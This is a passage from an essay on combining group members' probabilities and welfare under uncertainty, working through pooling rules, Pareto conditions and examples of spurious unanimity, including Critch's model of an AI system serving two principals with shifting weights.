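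| | Fails | Works without the backup | Works only with the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Linear pool | 0.105 | 0.495 | 0.400 |
| Geometric pool | 0.108 | 0.471 | 0.421 |

Neither stakeholder has changed their estimate of failure, and a working system is worth 1 whether or not it needs the backup. Yet the geometrically pooled probability of failure has risen from 0.048 to 0.108. The system's expected value is now about −0.19, so the group rejects it. Geometric pooling lowers the probability of working in this case because the stakeholders disagree sharply about whether the system will work with or without the backup.

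Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would already use the most detailed states possible, so nobody could divide them further. Real groups can't do this, but their members' own estimates also tend to change when someone points out new possibilities, and then the linear pool changes too. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't justify a formula that changes the group's estimate of failure when no member's estimate has changed. A group using geometric pooling should at least settle the list of states before anyone knows which list favours which decision.

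### When agreed estimates mislead

A group can go wrong even by adopting an estimate that all its members share. Mongin shows this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd.

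If one ball in ten is white, a person who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so gives an even total of white balls a probability of 0.1. A person who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9. If both people say that an odd total is more likely, the observer can work out that both drew white balls. The total is then two, which is even, so their unanimous judgement is wrong.

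The example also undermines Mongin's proposal to apply the Pareto principle only when people agree for the same reasons. If both people could win the same prize, both would rather bet on "odd" than on "even", and they would agree on the reasons, including the probabilities. The observer should still prefer to bet on "even".

The trouble arises in this example because the two people have different private information, the observer sees only their estimates, and they don't tell each other those estimates. If they did, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would switch to "even". Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges would always be enough.

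Complementary ignorance, seen earlier in the coloured ball example, has the same effect in an example from Brandl. Two people initially think that three horses are equally likely to win a race. One privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other privately learns that horse 2 can't. Both now give horse 3 a probability of one half, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that one of the other two will win. Under the restricted Pareto condition, the group must also be indifferent, even though the two people's combined information shows that horse 3 will win.

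| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the group needs the geometric veto, because each zero reflects something a member knows. The veto was dangerous when stakeholder 1 might just have been overconfident, and the formula treats a zero the same way in both cases.

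Geometric pooling also works only if the states include what people have learned. In Mongin's urn, pooling the two estimates of 0.1 for "even" gives 0.1 under either formula. If the observer instead lists all four combinations of balls, each person rules out two of them, and only "both white" has a nonzero probability after multiplication. In practice, the missing information is more likely to be a test result. Suppose two engineers both start with a failure probability of 0.20, and each privately runs an independent test whose result is nine times as likely if the system will work as if it will fail. Both arrive at 2.7 percent, and pooling their estimates gives 2.7 percent under either formula. But the two tests together divide the odds of failure by 81, lowering the probability to about 0.3 percent.

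Asking the engineers for their test results would usually be simpler. Brandl points out that the problem disappears if people can share their information and have a common interest in doing so. The stakeholders in the shared-harm case have that common interest, but the two districts may not. Brandl adds that people may disagree even when they have the same information, as the duellists plausibly do.

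Sharing private information isn't always enough, though. Dietrich imagines a group whose members all believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some think the government's advisers predicted this harm and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Their agreement about the probability rests on conflicting beliefs, as the districts' agreement about the plant does. Dietrich's Minimal Pareto condition avoids such cases by applying only when people agree about everything, including what the advisers said.

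### Separating the estimate from the welfare weights

Because of these examples, some economists doubt that a theorem about preferences should determine the pooling formula. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, describe each state by two facts. People agree on the odds of one, such as the result of a coin toss, but may disagree on the odds of the other, such as where a leak will go. Mongin and Pivato apply the Pareto principle to final outcomes and to gambles on the coin once the leak's direction is known, but not to gambles on the leak.

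Together with their conditions on rational choice, this makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights. The theorem doesn't tie the group's probability for the leak to the members' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato count this as an advantage over the 2004 theorem, because a group that can depart from the average can avoid both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance.

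Pivato and Tchouante share this view and add that different pooling formulas suit different circumstances. For example, a group should consider whether two engineers' estimates rest on the same test or on separate ones when combining them, but this doesn't affect how much each engineer's welfare counts. Pivato and Tchouante treat how cautious the group should be when it doesn't know the odds as a third question, a matter of prudence.

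Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that a group that pools beliefs separately from values must sometimes choose one act when every member prefers another, unless one member alone determines the group's beliefs. A supporter of separate pooling can accept this when the agreement is spurious, as in the plant example. It is harder to accept when people have the same stakes and their estimates all favour the same act, and Mongin and Pivato's conditions allow a group to overrule them even then. Pivato and Tchouante's additional condition on bets prevents this, but for people with exact probabilities it brings back the linear average and the problem in the horses example.

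Another objection is that a person's preferences may not reveal their beliefs. North's expected value of 0.5 for the plant is the sum of two products, −0.45 and 0.95. Both products would be the same if North gave each state a probability of one half and valued the results at −0.9 and 1.9. North's choices would then fit believing that the leak is equally likely to go either way and caring less about gains and losses if it comes north. Only the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state rules this out, and Dietrich notes that choices alone can't test that assumption.

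Some economists conclude that talk of beliefs behind preferences is meaningless, and that the ordinary Pareto principle should therefore be kept. Others think beliefs are real but hard to observe, which gives them a reason to be more suspicious of unanimous preferences. Anyone who wants to pool beliefs separately has to take the second view. That view seems reasonable for the stakeholders, who can say what they think the probability of failure is and explain why.

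Under Brandl's conditions, the group's probability can't depend on anyone's utilities, whereas Dietrich's conditions allow the weights on people's beliefs to depend on utilities. A group could therefore give people with more to lose more say over the probability estimate. Mongin and Pivato could object that having more to lose doesn't make someone a better judge of the odds, and that welfare weights can already account for the loss.

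This objection is convincing, but it doesn't settle which formula the group should use. Evidence could help, such as records of the stakeholders' past estimates on questions with known answers. Without such evidence, choosing between 0.105 and 0.048 in effect decides whether to use the system, and each stakeholder can see which formula favours their side.

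## How should the stakeholders' welfare be weighted?

In the shared-harm case, a group that has settled on a probability of failure needs no welfare weights, because both stakeholders gain and lose the same amounts. The two districts need weights, but the theorems of Harsanyi and of Gilboa and colleagues do not determine them, and a weight means little unless both districts' welfare is measured on a common scale.

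Suppose North describes its utilities as +10 if spared and −90 if struck, instead of +1 and −9. None of its choices change. But if the group simply adds the districts' utilities, the plant is now worth this much:

- If the leak reaches North: −90 + 1 = −89
- If the leak reaches South: 10 − 9 = 1

The total used to be −8 whether the leak went north or south. Now it is 1 if the leak goes south and −89 if it goes north, so a group that is 99 percent sure the leak will go south would build the plant, because the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−89) = 0.10. Cutting North's weight to a tenth would restore the total of −8 in both cases, but the theorems don't require the group to do that.

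Brandl points out that the formula can fail to rule out any ranking of the outcomes. If negative weights are allowed and there are at least as many people as possible outcomes, their utility functions usually vary enough that any utility function is a weighted sum of them. The group could then find weights to fit whatever ranking it liked.

Mongin proved in 1994 that if Harsanyi's conditions hold and the group's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two, the weights must stay the same whatever people's utilities are. Treating everyone symmetrically then makes the weights equal. But this rule takes utility functions as its input, so North could still change the result by multiplying its utilities by ten.

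### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, fix the scale using only people's preferences. Each person's worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, and the group adds up these scores. Both of North's descriptions then give the same numbers: 0 if struck, 0.9 with no plant and 1 if spared. Refusing the plant scores 1.8 in total, and building it scores 1 wherever the leak goes.

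The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. One of them is that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Brandl gives an example of what this excludes. Option f is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, option g is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and option h is worth the same amount to both, somewhere between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank h in the same place whether that amount is 0.01 or 0.99, although it seems reasonable to rank h last at 0.01 and first at 0.99.

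Dhillon and Mertens drop the requirement that the group ignore how strong people's preferences are. They keep weakened versions of Arrow's conditions and prove that the only rule satisfying them all is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up.

The obvious objection is that some people have far more to lose than others. Suppose a council must choose between two road layouts. The first delays ambulances, and Clara, who has a heart condition, will die because of it. The second adds a minute to David's drive to work. If these are the only outcomes, Clara's life and David's minute each span the full range from 0 to 1, so this weighting implies that the council should be indifferent between the layouts. It also implies that the council should choose the first layout and let Clara die if the second would delay two drivers.

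Brandl quotes Dhillon and Mertens's reply that the range must include each person's best and worst alternatives, "limited only by feasibility and justice". David could die too, so his death belongs on his scale. If he would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death to save the minute, then saving that minute is worth a millionth of his range.

This method gives an answer in the example, but whoever decides which outcomes count as feasible and just also decides the weights. If South's best possible outcome were +11 instead of +1, its range would double from 10 to 20, and a unit of South's original utility would count half as much as a unit of North's. The method also assumes that the distance between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for everyone, which is an ethical assumption rather than something people's choices reveal.

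Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, describes a practical difficulty with counting each person's best possible outcome as 1. One patient has disease A and another has disease B. Each values no treatment at 0, a good treatment at ½ and an excellent one at 1, so a good treatment for A alone ties with a good treatment for B alone. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the best the second patient can get. It then counts as 1, and the group must prefer it to a good treatment for A. Sprumont doesn't think this is necessarily wrong, but notes that the best possible outcome is often hard to identify.

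### Brandl's rule

Dhillon and Mertens worked with known odds. Brandl extends their approach to people who disagree about the odds. Besides the condition on newly acquired preferences described earlier, the theorem assumes the following:

- If everyone is indifferent between all acts, so is the group.
- No member can impose their probabilities on a group that would otherwise hold different ones.
- Small changes in people's preferences don't make the group's ranking jump.
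- Swapping people's names makes no difference.
- Redundant acts don't matter. An act is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some act in a smaller set. The group's ranking of that smaller set must stay the same when people change their minds about redundant acts, as long as those acts remain redundant.

The group's probability must then be the plain average already described, and its utility must be the sum

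u₀ = u₁ + … + uₙ

where each person's utility runs from 0 to 1.

Without the last two conditions on the list, a person's weights could depend on that person's own preferences, but not on anyone else's. The condition on redundant acts makes the weights constant, and the condition on names makes them equal. A group that drops the condition on names can give each person one weight for beliefs and a different one for welfare. Brandl suggests that unequal welfare weights could reflect that a decision has far-reaching consequences for some people and minor ones for others, but choosing the weights would be a difficult ethical problem.

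### Knowledge and stake

Pivato and Tchouante hold that the odds are a factual question and the weighing of interests an ethical one. If so, the two kinds of weight need different grounds. A belief weight should depend on what a person knows, and a person's influence on the welfare total should depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Knowledge and stakes do not always go together, as with an expert who has no stake in a decision or a badly exposed resident who has no expertise.

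Suppose the two stakeholders in the shared-harm case consult an engineer who has no stake in the system and puts the probability of failure at 0.05. If only people with a stake could influence the estimate, it would stay at 0.105 and the group would refuse the system. If the group gave the engineer a belief weight of 0.8 and each stakeholder 0.1, its estimate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.061. Using the system would then be worth 0.939 × 1 + 0.061 × (−10) = 0.33 to each stakeholder.

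Brandl's formula handles the engineer badly because it lets an interest unrelated to the system decide whether the group uses it. Someone who is indifferent between all acts has no influence on the group's probability, since their choices reveal no beliefs. But if the engineer cared about anything at all, even something the system can't affect, such as lunch, the formula would count all three estimates equally. The group's probability of failure would then be 0.087, just below the break-even probability, so the group would use the system.

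Basing welfare weights on knowledge would be equally odd. Suppose North has all the geologists, and the group therefore adopts North's probabilities and gives North a welfare weight of 0.95. As calculated earlier, the plant is then worth 0.05 to the group. The group would build it despite believing that the leak will almost certainly strike South, because South's lesser knowledge of geology would make its loss count for very little.

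Exposed people sometimes know things that experts don't, such as which streets flood in winter. That knowledge, rather than their exposure, is a good reason to give them a higher belief weight.

### Letting beliefs set the welfare weights

Sprumont's own rule ties the two together. It sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and computes each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities. It then multiplies the results instead of adding them, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining:

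V(f) = EU₁(f)^γ₁ × … × EUₙ(f)^γₙ

The weights γ₁ to γₙ add up to 1. They may depend on everyone's probabilities but not on anyone's utilities. If North multiplies its utilities by ten, every act's V rises by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Nobody needs to identify anyone's best outcome either, which avoids the difficulty with the two diseases.

Sprumont proves that these are the only rules that respect unanimous preferences and indifferences, avoid sudden jumps, and ensure that adding an outcome nobody finds worse than their previous worst doesn't change the ranking of existing acts. The ranking can change if the new outcome becomes somebody's worst.

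In the shared-harm case, if failure is set at 0, not using the system is worth 10 to each stakeholder. Using it is worth 10.89 to stakeholder 1 and 8.80 to stakeholder 2. With equal weights, V is about 9.79 for using the system and 10 for not using it, so the group doesn't use it. The group uses it if stakeholder 1's weight is above about 0.60.

The theorem doesn't determine how the weights should depend on beliefs. Even if the weights can't depend on people's names, the group could give a weight of 0.7 to whoever thinks failure is less likely. Sprumont also considers requiring that the labels of the states not matter, which would exclude that rule but leave many others.

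It is hard to see why someone's loss should count for less because of what they or others think about the odds. Sprumont defends this by arguing that preferences may not reveal beliefs. Savage and Robert Aumann discussed the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill. He may think her death very likely but give that state little weight, because he would enjoy nothing without her. If such weights can't be mistaken, a group has less reason to overrule a preference that everyone shares. The defence is plausible for the husband but less so for the stakeholders, who can say directly what they believe.

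The rule also accepts the plant. If the struck outcome is worth 0, the plant is worth 9.5 to each district and having no plant is worth 9, so V is higher for the plant whatever the weights are.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen and Weymark object that a sum of utilities taken from gambles need not measure welfare, and their objection still holds when utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose deafness would make two people's lives worse by the same amount. One would accept a 2 percent risk of death to avoid it. The other is more frightened of gambling with death and would accept only 0.1 percent. If death is 0 and good health is 1 for both, deafness lowers the first person's utility by 0.02 and the second's by 0.001, so the group counts the first person's deafness 20 times as heavily.

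A 0-to-1 scale addresses Sen's other complaint, that the weights depend on the choice of utility functions. But Mongin reports that Sen also wanted an independent way to specify those functions, and the scale still derives them from preferences between gambles. Greaves replies that welfare may have no other numerical scale. If so, the factor of 20 is less troubling, though it is still awkward for anyone who thinks the two people would suffer equally.

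Harsanyi had another way to compare people's welfare, which here means asking whether it would be worse to be a resident of North when the leak goes north or a resident of South when it goes south. He assumed that everyone would give the same answer if they didn't know whose life they would have. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that this assumption is much disputed. If people's answers differ, the group again has to decide whose answer to use.

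### Who bears the loss

Adding utilities also ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose the firm raises the spared district's benefit from +1 to +11. The total is now +2 whichever district the leak reaches, so a group that adds utilities with equal weights builds the plant, though one district still ends up at −9.

If everyone thought the leak equally likely to go either way, both districts would expect ½ × 11 + ½ × (−9) = 1 from the improved plant. Because these expectations are equal, a group that tried to reduce inequality in what people expect would also build it. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009, a working paper published as a journal article in 2010) gives a similar example about climate change. In one scenario the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both leave a much worse distribution than before,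 but a group that looks only at expectations considers the change harmless if nobody's expected utility falls.

Alternatively, a group could give extra importance to whoever is worse off in each state, for example by adding the square roots of people's utilities. But this makes the group too cautious when there is no inequality. In the shared-harm case, each stakeholder's utility is 0 if the system fails, 10 if there is no system and 11 if the system works. The group would use the system only if (1 − p) × √11 were greater than √10, which requires a failure probability p below 0.047. If everyone agreed that p was 0.08, both stakeholders would want the system and they would always be equally well off, but the group would refuse it.

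Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each state's distribution into its "equally distributed equivalent". This is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The group then takes the expected value of these levels. With square roots, the level for n people is

e = ((√u₁ + … + √uₙ) / n)²

For the improved plant, if the struck district's utility is set at 0, utility is 9 without the plant and 20 in the spared district. Then e = ((0 + √20) / 2)² = 5, which is less than 9, so the group refuses the plant whichever district the leak will hit. In the shared-harm case, e is the utility that both stakeholders get, and the break-even probability is again 1/11.

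Fleurbaey derives this general form from three conditions. If one act gives at least as good a distribution as another in every state, the group must not rank it lower. When everyone is sure to end up equal, the group must follow their shared expected utility. When there is no uncertainty, it must prefer what makes everyone better off. By the first condition, replacing each state's distribution with its equal equivalent leaves an act as good as before. Everyone is then sure to end up equal, so by the second condition the group must rank the acts by expected utility. The conditions don't determine how much the group should dislike inequality, and the square root is only one choice.

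Some people reject the condition on equal risks because a failure that hits everyone at once would be a catastrophe. Fleurbaey thinks this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, whose losses the calculation should already include.

Fleurbaey assumes a single evaluator with one probability for each state, so a group that disagrees about the odds must agree on an estimate before applying the criterion. The criterion also goes against some unanimous preferences even when everyone agrees on the odds. If the leak were equally likely to go either way, both districts would want the improved plant, but the group would still refuse it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about full information supports the refusal, since a group with this much concern for equality would reject the plant whichever state it knew to be true.

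A more practical drawback is that people whom a decision can't affect may change its result. If the shared-harm case also includes a bystander who stays at 10 whatever happens, the break-even probability under the square-root formula falls from 0.091 to 0.069, because a failure would now leave the stakeholders far behind someone else. That may be reasonable if the bystander is a neighbour. But the bystander could also be someone who died long ago, and Fleurbaey accepts that having to take account of the "utility of the dead" in decisions would be cumbersome. A plain sum avoids this problem, because an unaffected person adds the same amount to every total.

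## What does keeping full unanimity cost?

A coherent group that gives both districts substantial weight must refuse the plant, even though both want it. Someone who thinks a group should not overrule all its members can keep the Pareto principle in full and give up coherence instead. The simplest way is the ex ante welfare rule, which computes each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities and ranks acts by the weighted sum. If everyone prefers f to g, every term in the sum is higher for f, so the group prefers f too.

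### Who counts in which state

With a weight of one half for each district, the plant is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the group, and having no plant is worth 0. The group therefore builds it, even though the districts' utilities add up to −8 wherever the leak goes. To see how this happens, we can split the 0.5 by state. Each product below is a welfare weight times a district's probability times its utility, with North first:

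- Leak reaches North: 0.5 × 0.05 × (−9) + 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.25
- Leak reaches South: 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × (−9) = 0.25

Both states count in the plant's favour because, as noted earlier, each district has little influence in the state where it suffers.

The rule breaks statewise dominance, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if it would prefer the first option's outcome in every state. With the districts weighted equally, the group would reject both a plant sure to leak north and a plant sure to leak south. It accepts this plant only because the districts disagree about which way it will leak.

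This gives the group a reason to avoid information. Suppose a free geological survey could establish where the leak would go, and both districts would believe the result. A group that kept its equal weights would then refuse the plant, whatever the survey found. Each district expects 0 if the survey goes ahead and 0.5 if it doesn't, so each would give up almost 0.5 to prevent it, and a group that follows their unanimous preference would do the same.

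We can still describe the group as maximising expected utility if we let its utility function change with the state. For example, the group could give each state a probability of one half. If the leak reaches North, the group would value outcomes at 0.05 times North's utility plus 0.95 times South's, and if the leak reaches South, it would swap these weights. But the same ranking also fits a group that puts the probability of a leak to the north at 0.9 and has suitably different utilities, so we can't infer from the ranking how likely the group thinks each leak is. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) report in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* that Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi obtained a similar rule in 2006 by dropping the requirement that a group's tastes stay the same across states.

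Decision analysts have also derived the weighted sum without assuming the Pareto principle. They assume at the start that each member maximises expected utility, but not that the group does. The group treats its members' expected utilities as separate objectives, as a firm might treat cost and speed. Its ranking must meet an independence condition, which says, roughly, that its attitude to changes in one member's expected utility doesn't depend on the levels of the others'. The group's value for an act is then a weighted average of the members' expected utilities, with weights that the group must choose together.

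That is convenient for a committee that can't agree on probabilities and wants to get on with its analysis. But the derivation assumes that what members expect is all that matters to the group, which Mongin rejects in his argument about conflicting reasons. By adopting the rule, the group gives up statewise dominance and a risk estimate that anyone could check against evidence.

### A machine with two principals

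The rule has a further consequence when a group makes a series of decisions. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a machine that two parties, its principals, build or buy to act for both of them. The principals could be two nations that share a powerful AI system, or a couple with a domestic robot. They have different utilities and different beliefs about what the machine will observe. They choose a policy, which specifies what the machine does after every possible sequence of observations. They want the policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both, each judging by their own probabilities.

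In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when it sees red and everything to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

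A robot with fixed welfare weights can't follow it. Whatever colour it sees, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if her share is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these options and could choose between them based on the colour, but one of the two people still can't expect more than 20.

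Critch's theorem describes how the weights have to move. Since the machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, it can achieve any mixture of the expected utilities that two policies offer. The achievable pairs of expected utilities therefore form a region without dents, and at any Pareto-optimal point a straight line touches the region's edge. The slope of that line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, such that the chosen policy π maximises

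w₁ × EU₁(π) + w₂ × EU₂(π)

This is the ex ante welfare rule, applied to whole policies. Now let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that the principals gave in advance to an observation o, and let EU₁(π | o) be what principal 1 expects from the policy after o. Splitting both expected utilities by observation turns the sum into

Σₒ [w₁P₁(o) × EU₁(π | o) + w₂P₂(o) × EU₂(π | o)]

The machine's actions after seeing o affect only the term for o, so the best policy maximises each term separately. After o, the machine must therefore use the weights w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o), which are each principal's original weight multiplied by the probability that principal gave to o. After a longer history, it uses the probability each principal gave to all the observations so far, given the machine's actions. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the machine behaves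 as it would with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

When Alice and Bob's robot observes red, their weights move from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour, so she gets the cake. North had given a probability of 0.95 to the leak reaching South, and South had given it 0.05. If the leak does reach South, the districts' weights shift even more, from 1:1 to 19:1 in favour of North, the spared district.

These moving weights remove the group's reason to avoid the survey. Suppose the survey shows that the leak will reach South. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the plant is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5, so the group still builds it, as it would have without the survey. The group is now consistent over time, but it builds a plant that everyone knows will ruin South.

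The same multiplication causes no problem in the shared-harm case, because the stakeholders have identical utilities. After the favourable test result, it gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, the same as updating the linear pool did. This shift changes only the estimated probability of failure, whereas in the case of the districts it also changes how much each district's losses count.

### Is the shift a fair settlement?

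Both districts would choose these terms in advance, since each expects to gain from them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the shift to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't affect either person's plans, but once they have bet, it determines who gets the money. Few people would think the loser had been wronged.

They also argue, on practical grounds, that a shared machine is more attractive to its principals if it settles such bets. If two nations can't agree on terms for a shared AI system, they may each build their own and race to finish first, which leaves both with less time for safety. On this view, moving weights are worth having because they make a deal more likely.

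The comparison with a $100 bet is less convincing for the plant, because someone who loses $100 on a trivia question loses only money, while South suffers the leak and also loses most of its claim to help afterward. Suppose that after the leak reaches South, the group could pay for a clean-up that would raise South's utility by 5 and lower North's by 1. At equal weights, the clean-up is worth doing. At 19:1, South's gain counts for 5 and North's loss for 19, so the group refuses.

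The districts would all have turned down a promise to clean up, but their agreement would have depended on their having different forecasts. Each thought that it would be the one to pay, so each would have expected the promise to be worth 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.70. If they had shared any single forecast, at least one of them would have wanted the promise. A defender could point out that they would have refused it unanimously, but this is the same kind of agreement as their agreement on the plant.

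Critch calls the result "a little counterintuitive", since the machine gives more weight to both the beliefs and the interests of the better forecaster. The proof treats the machine as if a hidden coin had decided which principal is right. If the coin lands on North, then North's beliefs are true and North's utility is the one to maximise. Critch describes the coin as a fiction and notes that many people would regard this mixing of facts and values as an error. It does seem to be an error here, because North's forecast is a good reason to consult North about the next leak, but not to discount South's losses by a factor of 19.

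The shift can also be very large. If South had been certain that the leak would reach North, South's weight would fall to zero and stay there, because no later multiplication can restore it. Modest disagreements also compound. If one principal gives each of 20 successive readings a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.5, the weights end up at about 38:1.

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Critch considers this unrealistic if, say, Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She should then revise her own estimate, and might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information. Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights, since even a machine that serves only one principal is Pareto optimal. The parties must still bargain over w₁ and w₂, considering what each could get without a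 deal.

Another difficulty is getting people to report their beliefs honestly, which Critch leaves for later work. In the cake example, Alice could pretend to think that red and green are equally likely. With equal starting weights, the robot would give her the whole cake if it saw red and half if it saw green. She would expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real probabilities, instead of 27. Bob would expect 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from splitting the cake.

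Critch and Russell add that such a contract can help only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. South would have a strong reason not to, since it would do better under almost any renegotiation. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the theorem into a framework for machines that learn from experience in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets in a simple environment. The agent keeps an estimate of how the hidden coin fell, and as it revises that estimate with each observation, it also revises whom to serve.

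All this can be a fair bargain over money or cake between people who know what they could lose. I would reject the rule when people's basic welfare is at stake, because no one in the group could be sure that it would continue to care about them.

### A group that can stay silent

A group could instead leave some pairs of acts unranked. It could judge acts by a range of probabilities, as the two politicians did, and rank one act above another only if it is better throughout the range. In the shared-harm case, the range could run between the two stakeholders' estimates, from 0.01 to 0.20. Anything that both stakeholders prefer is also better at every probability in that range, so the group would respect all their agreements. But the system is worth 0.89 at a probability of 0.01 and −1.2 at 0.20, so the group would have no view on whether to use it.

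The freedom to withhold judgment doesn't help with the plant, because the group may use it only where its members disagree, and the districts agree. Under a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues, the group could give weight to both districts only if their probability ranges overlapped, and 0.95 and 0.05 don't overlap.

If the districts' ranges overlapped, the districts could no longer agree for conflicting reasons. Each would prefer the plant only if it expected a gain at every probability in its range, including the shared ones. Since no single probability makes the plant good for both, they could not both prefer it.

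Perhaps the trouble is that a range has sharp edges, since it takes a probability fully seriously or ignores it. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people whose doubts are more gradual. Each person attaches a number c(p), zero or more, to every probability distribution p, and finds f at least as good as g if

EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g)

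for every p, where EUₚ is expected utility computed with p. The number c(p) works as an allowance. If a person finds p far-fetched, c(p) is large, and f may do much worse than g at p without losing its place. At least one distribution must have an allowance of zero, and such distributions are the ones the person considers most plausible. A plain range is the special case where the allowance is zero inside the range and infinite outside it.

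Suppose that North considers 0.95 the most plausible probability of the leak reaching South, and that its allowance for any other probability is ten times the distance from 0.95. It then compares the plant with no plant, which is worth 0, as follows:

| Probability that the leak reaches South | Plant's expected utility for North | North's allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
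| 0.50 | −4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | −8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The total is never below zero, so North finds the plant at least as good as no plant, even though North doesn't rule out any probability. If South's allowances are the mirror image, centred on 0.05, South reaches the same conclusion.

Nakamura proves that this flexibility isn't enough. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are finitely many states, and outcomes vary so widely that everyone's utility can rise or fall without limit.
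- Every member, and the group, ranks acts by the method just described, each with their own utility function and allowances.
- For each member, there are two outcomes which that member ranks and everyone else is indifferent between.
- If every member finds f at least as good as g, so does the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, and its allowances must satisfy

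c₀(p) ≥ wᵢ × cᵢ(p)

for every member i and every p. Wherever the group's allowance is zero, the allowance of every member with a positive weight must be zero as well. The group has to find something most plausible, so everyone who counts must find it most plausible too.

With weights of one half, the group's allowance for a probability q of the leak reaching South must be at least five times the distance from q to 0.95 and at least five times the distance from q to 0.05. The lowest value that meets both requirements is 2.25, at q = 0.5, so the allowance can never be zero and the group has to give one of the districts no weight. The group would still have to ignore one district if their opinions were less extreme, even if North's single most plausible probability were 0.50 and South's were 0.51, with otherwise similar allowances.

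Nakamura's proof relies on acts that affect only one person. Suppose a bet gives North +1 if the leak reaches South and −9 if it doesn't, and doesn't affect South. North accepts it, so the group must too. The same applies to South's similar bet on the leak reaching North. The group makes no allowance at the probability it finds most plausible, so both bets must at least break even there. North's bet breaks even or better only if the probability that the leak reaches South is at least 0.9, and South's only if that probability is at most 0.1.

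Nakamura shows that the same restriction follows from two weaker principles. The first requires the group to respect agreement about certain outcomes. The second concerns a pair of outcomes for each person, between which everyone else is indifferent. It requires the group to follow that person's judgement when comparing two acts that can lead only to those outcomes. Neither principle covers the districts' agreement on the plant, since the plant affects both of them, so the result is hard to avoid by excluding spurious unanimity.

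The inequality doesn't always guarantee that the group respects its members. Suppose there are two states, and two people with the same utilities both use an allowance of 2p when the second state has probability p. Act f yields 2 to each of them in the second state, act g yields 4, and both acts yield 0 in the first. For every p, f's expected utility plus the allowance is 2p + 2p, which equals g's expected utility of 4p, so both people find f at least as good as g. A group with equal weights and an allowance of p meets the theorem's condition. But at p = 1, its total for f is only 2 + 1 = 3, which is less than 4, so it doesn't find f at least as good as g.

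A group can respect every agreement if all its members share a most plausible probability. Nakamura proves that a group with a plain range does this exactly when its range contains only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds most plausible. That range can be a single probability, which makes the group coherent. So whenever a flexible group could respect every agreement without ignoring anyone, an ordinary coherent group could too.

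Gradual doubts can also make a ranking intransitive. Suppose the allowance at some probability is 1, and at that probability f is worth 1 less than g, and g is worth 1 less than h. Then f can count as at least as good as g, and g as at least as good as h, but f cannot count as at least as good as h, because it is worth 2 less, which is more than the allowance. Nakamura thinks this may be reasonable in a description of how people choose but admits that it is more controversial for a group.

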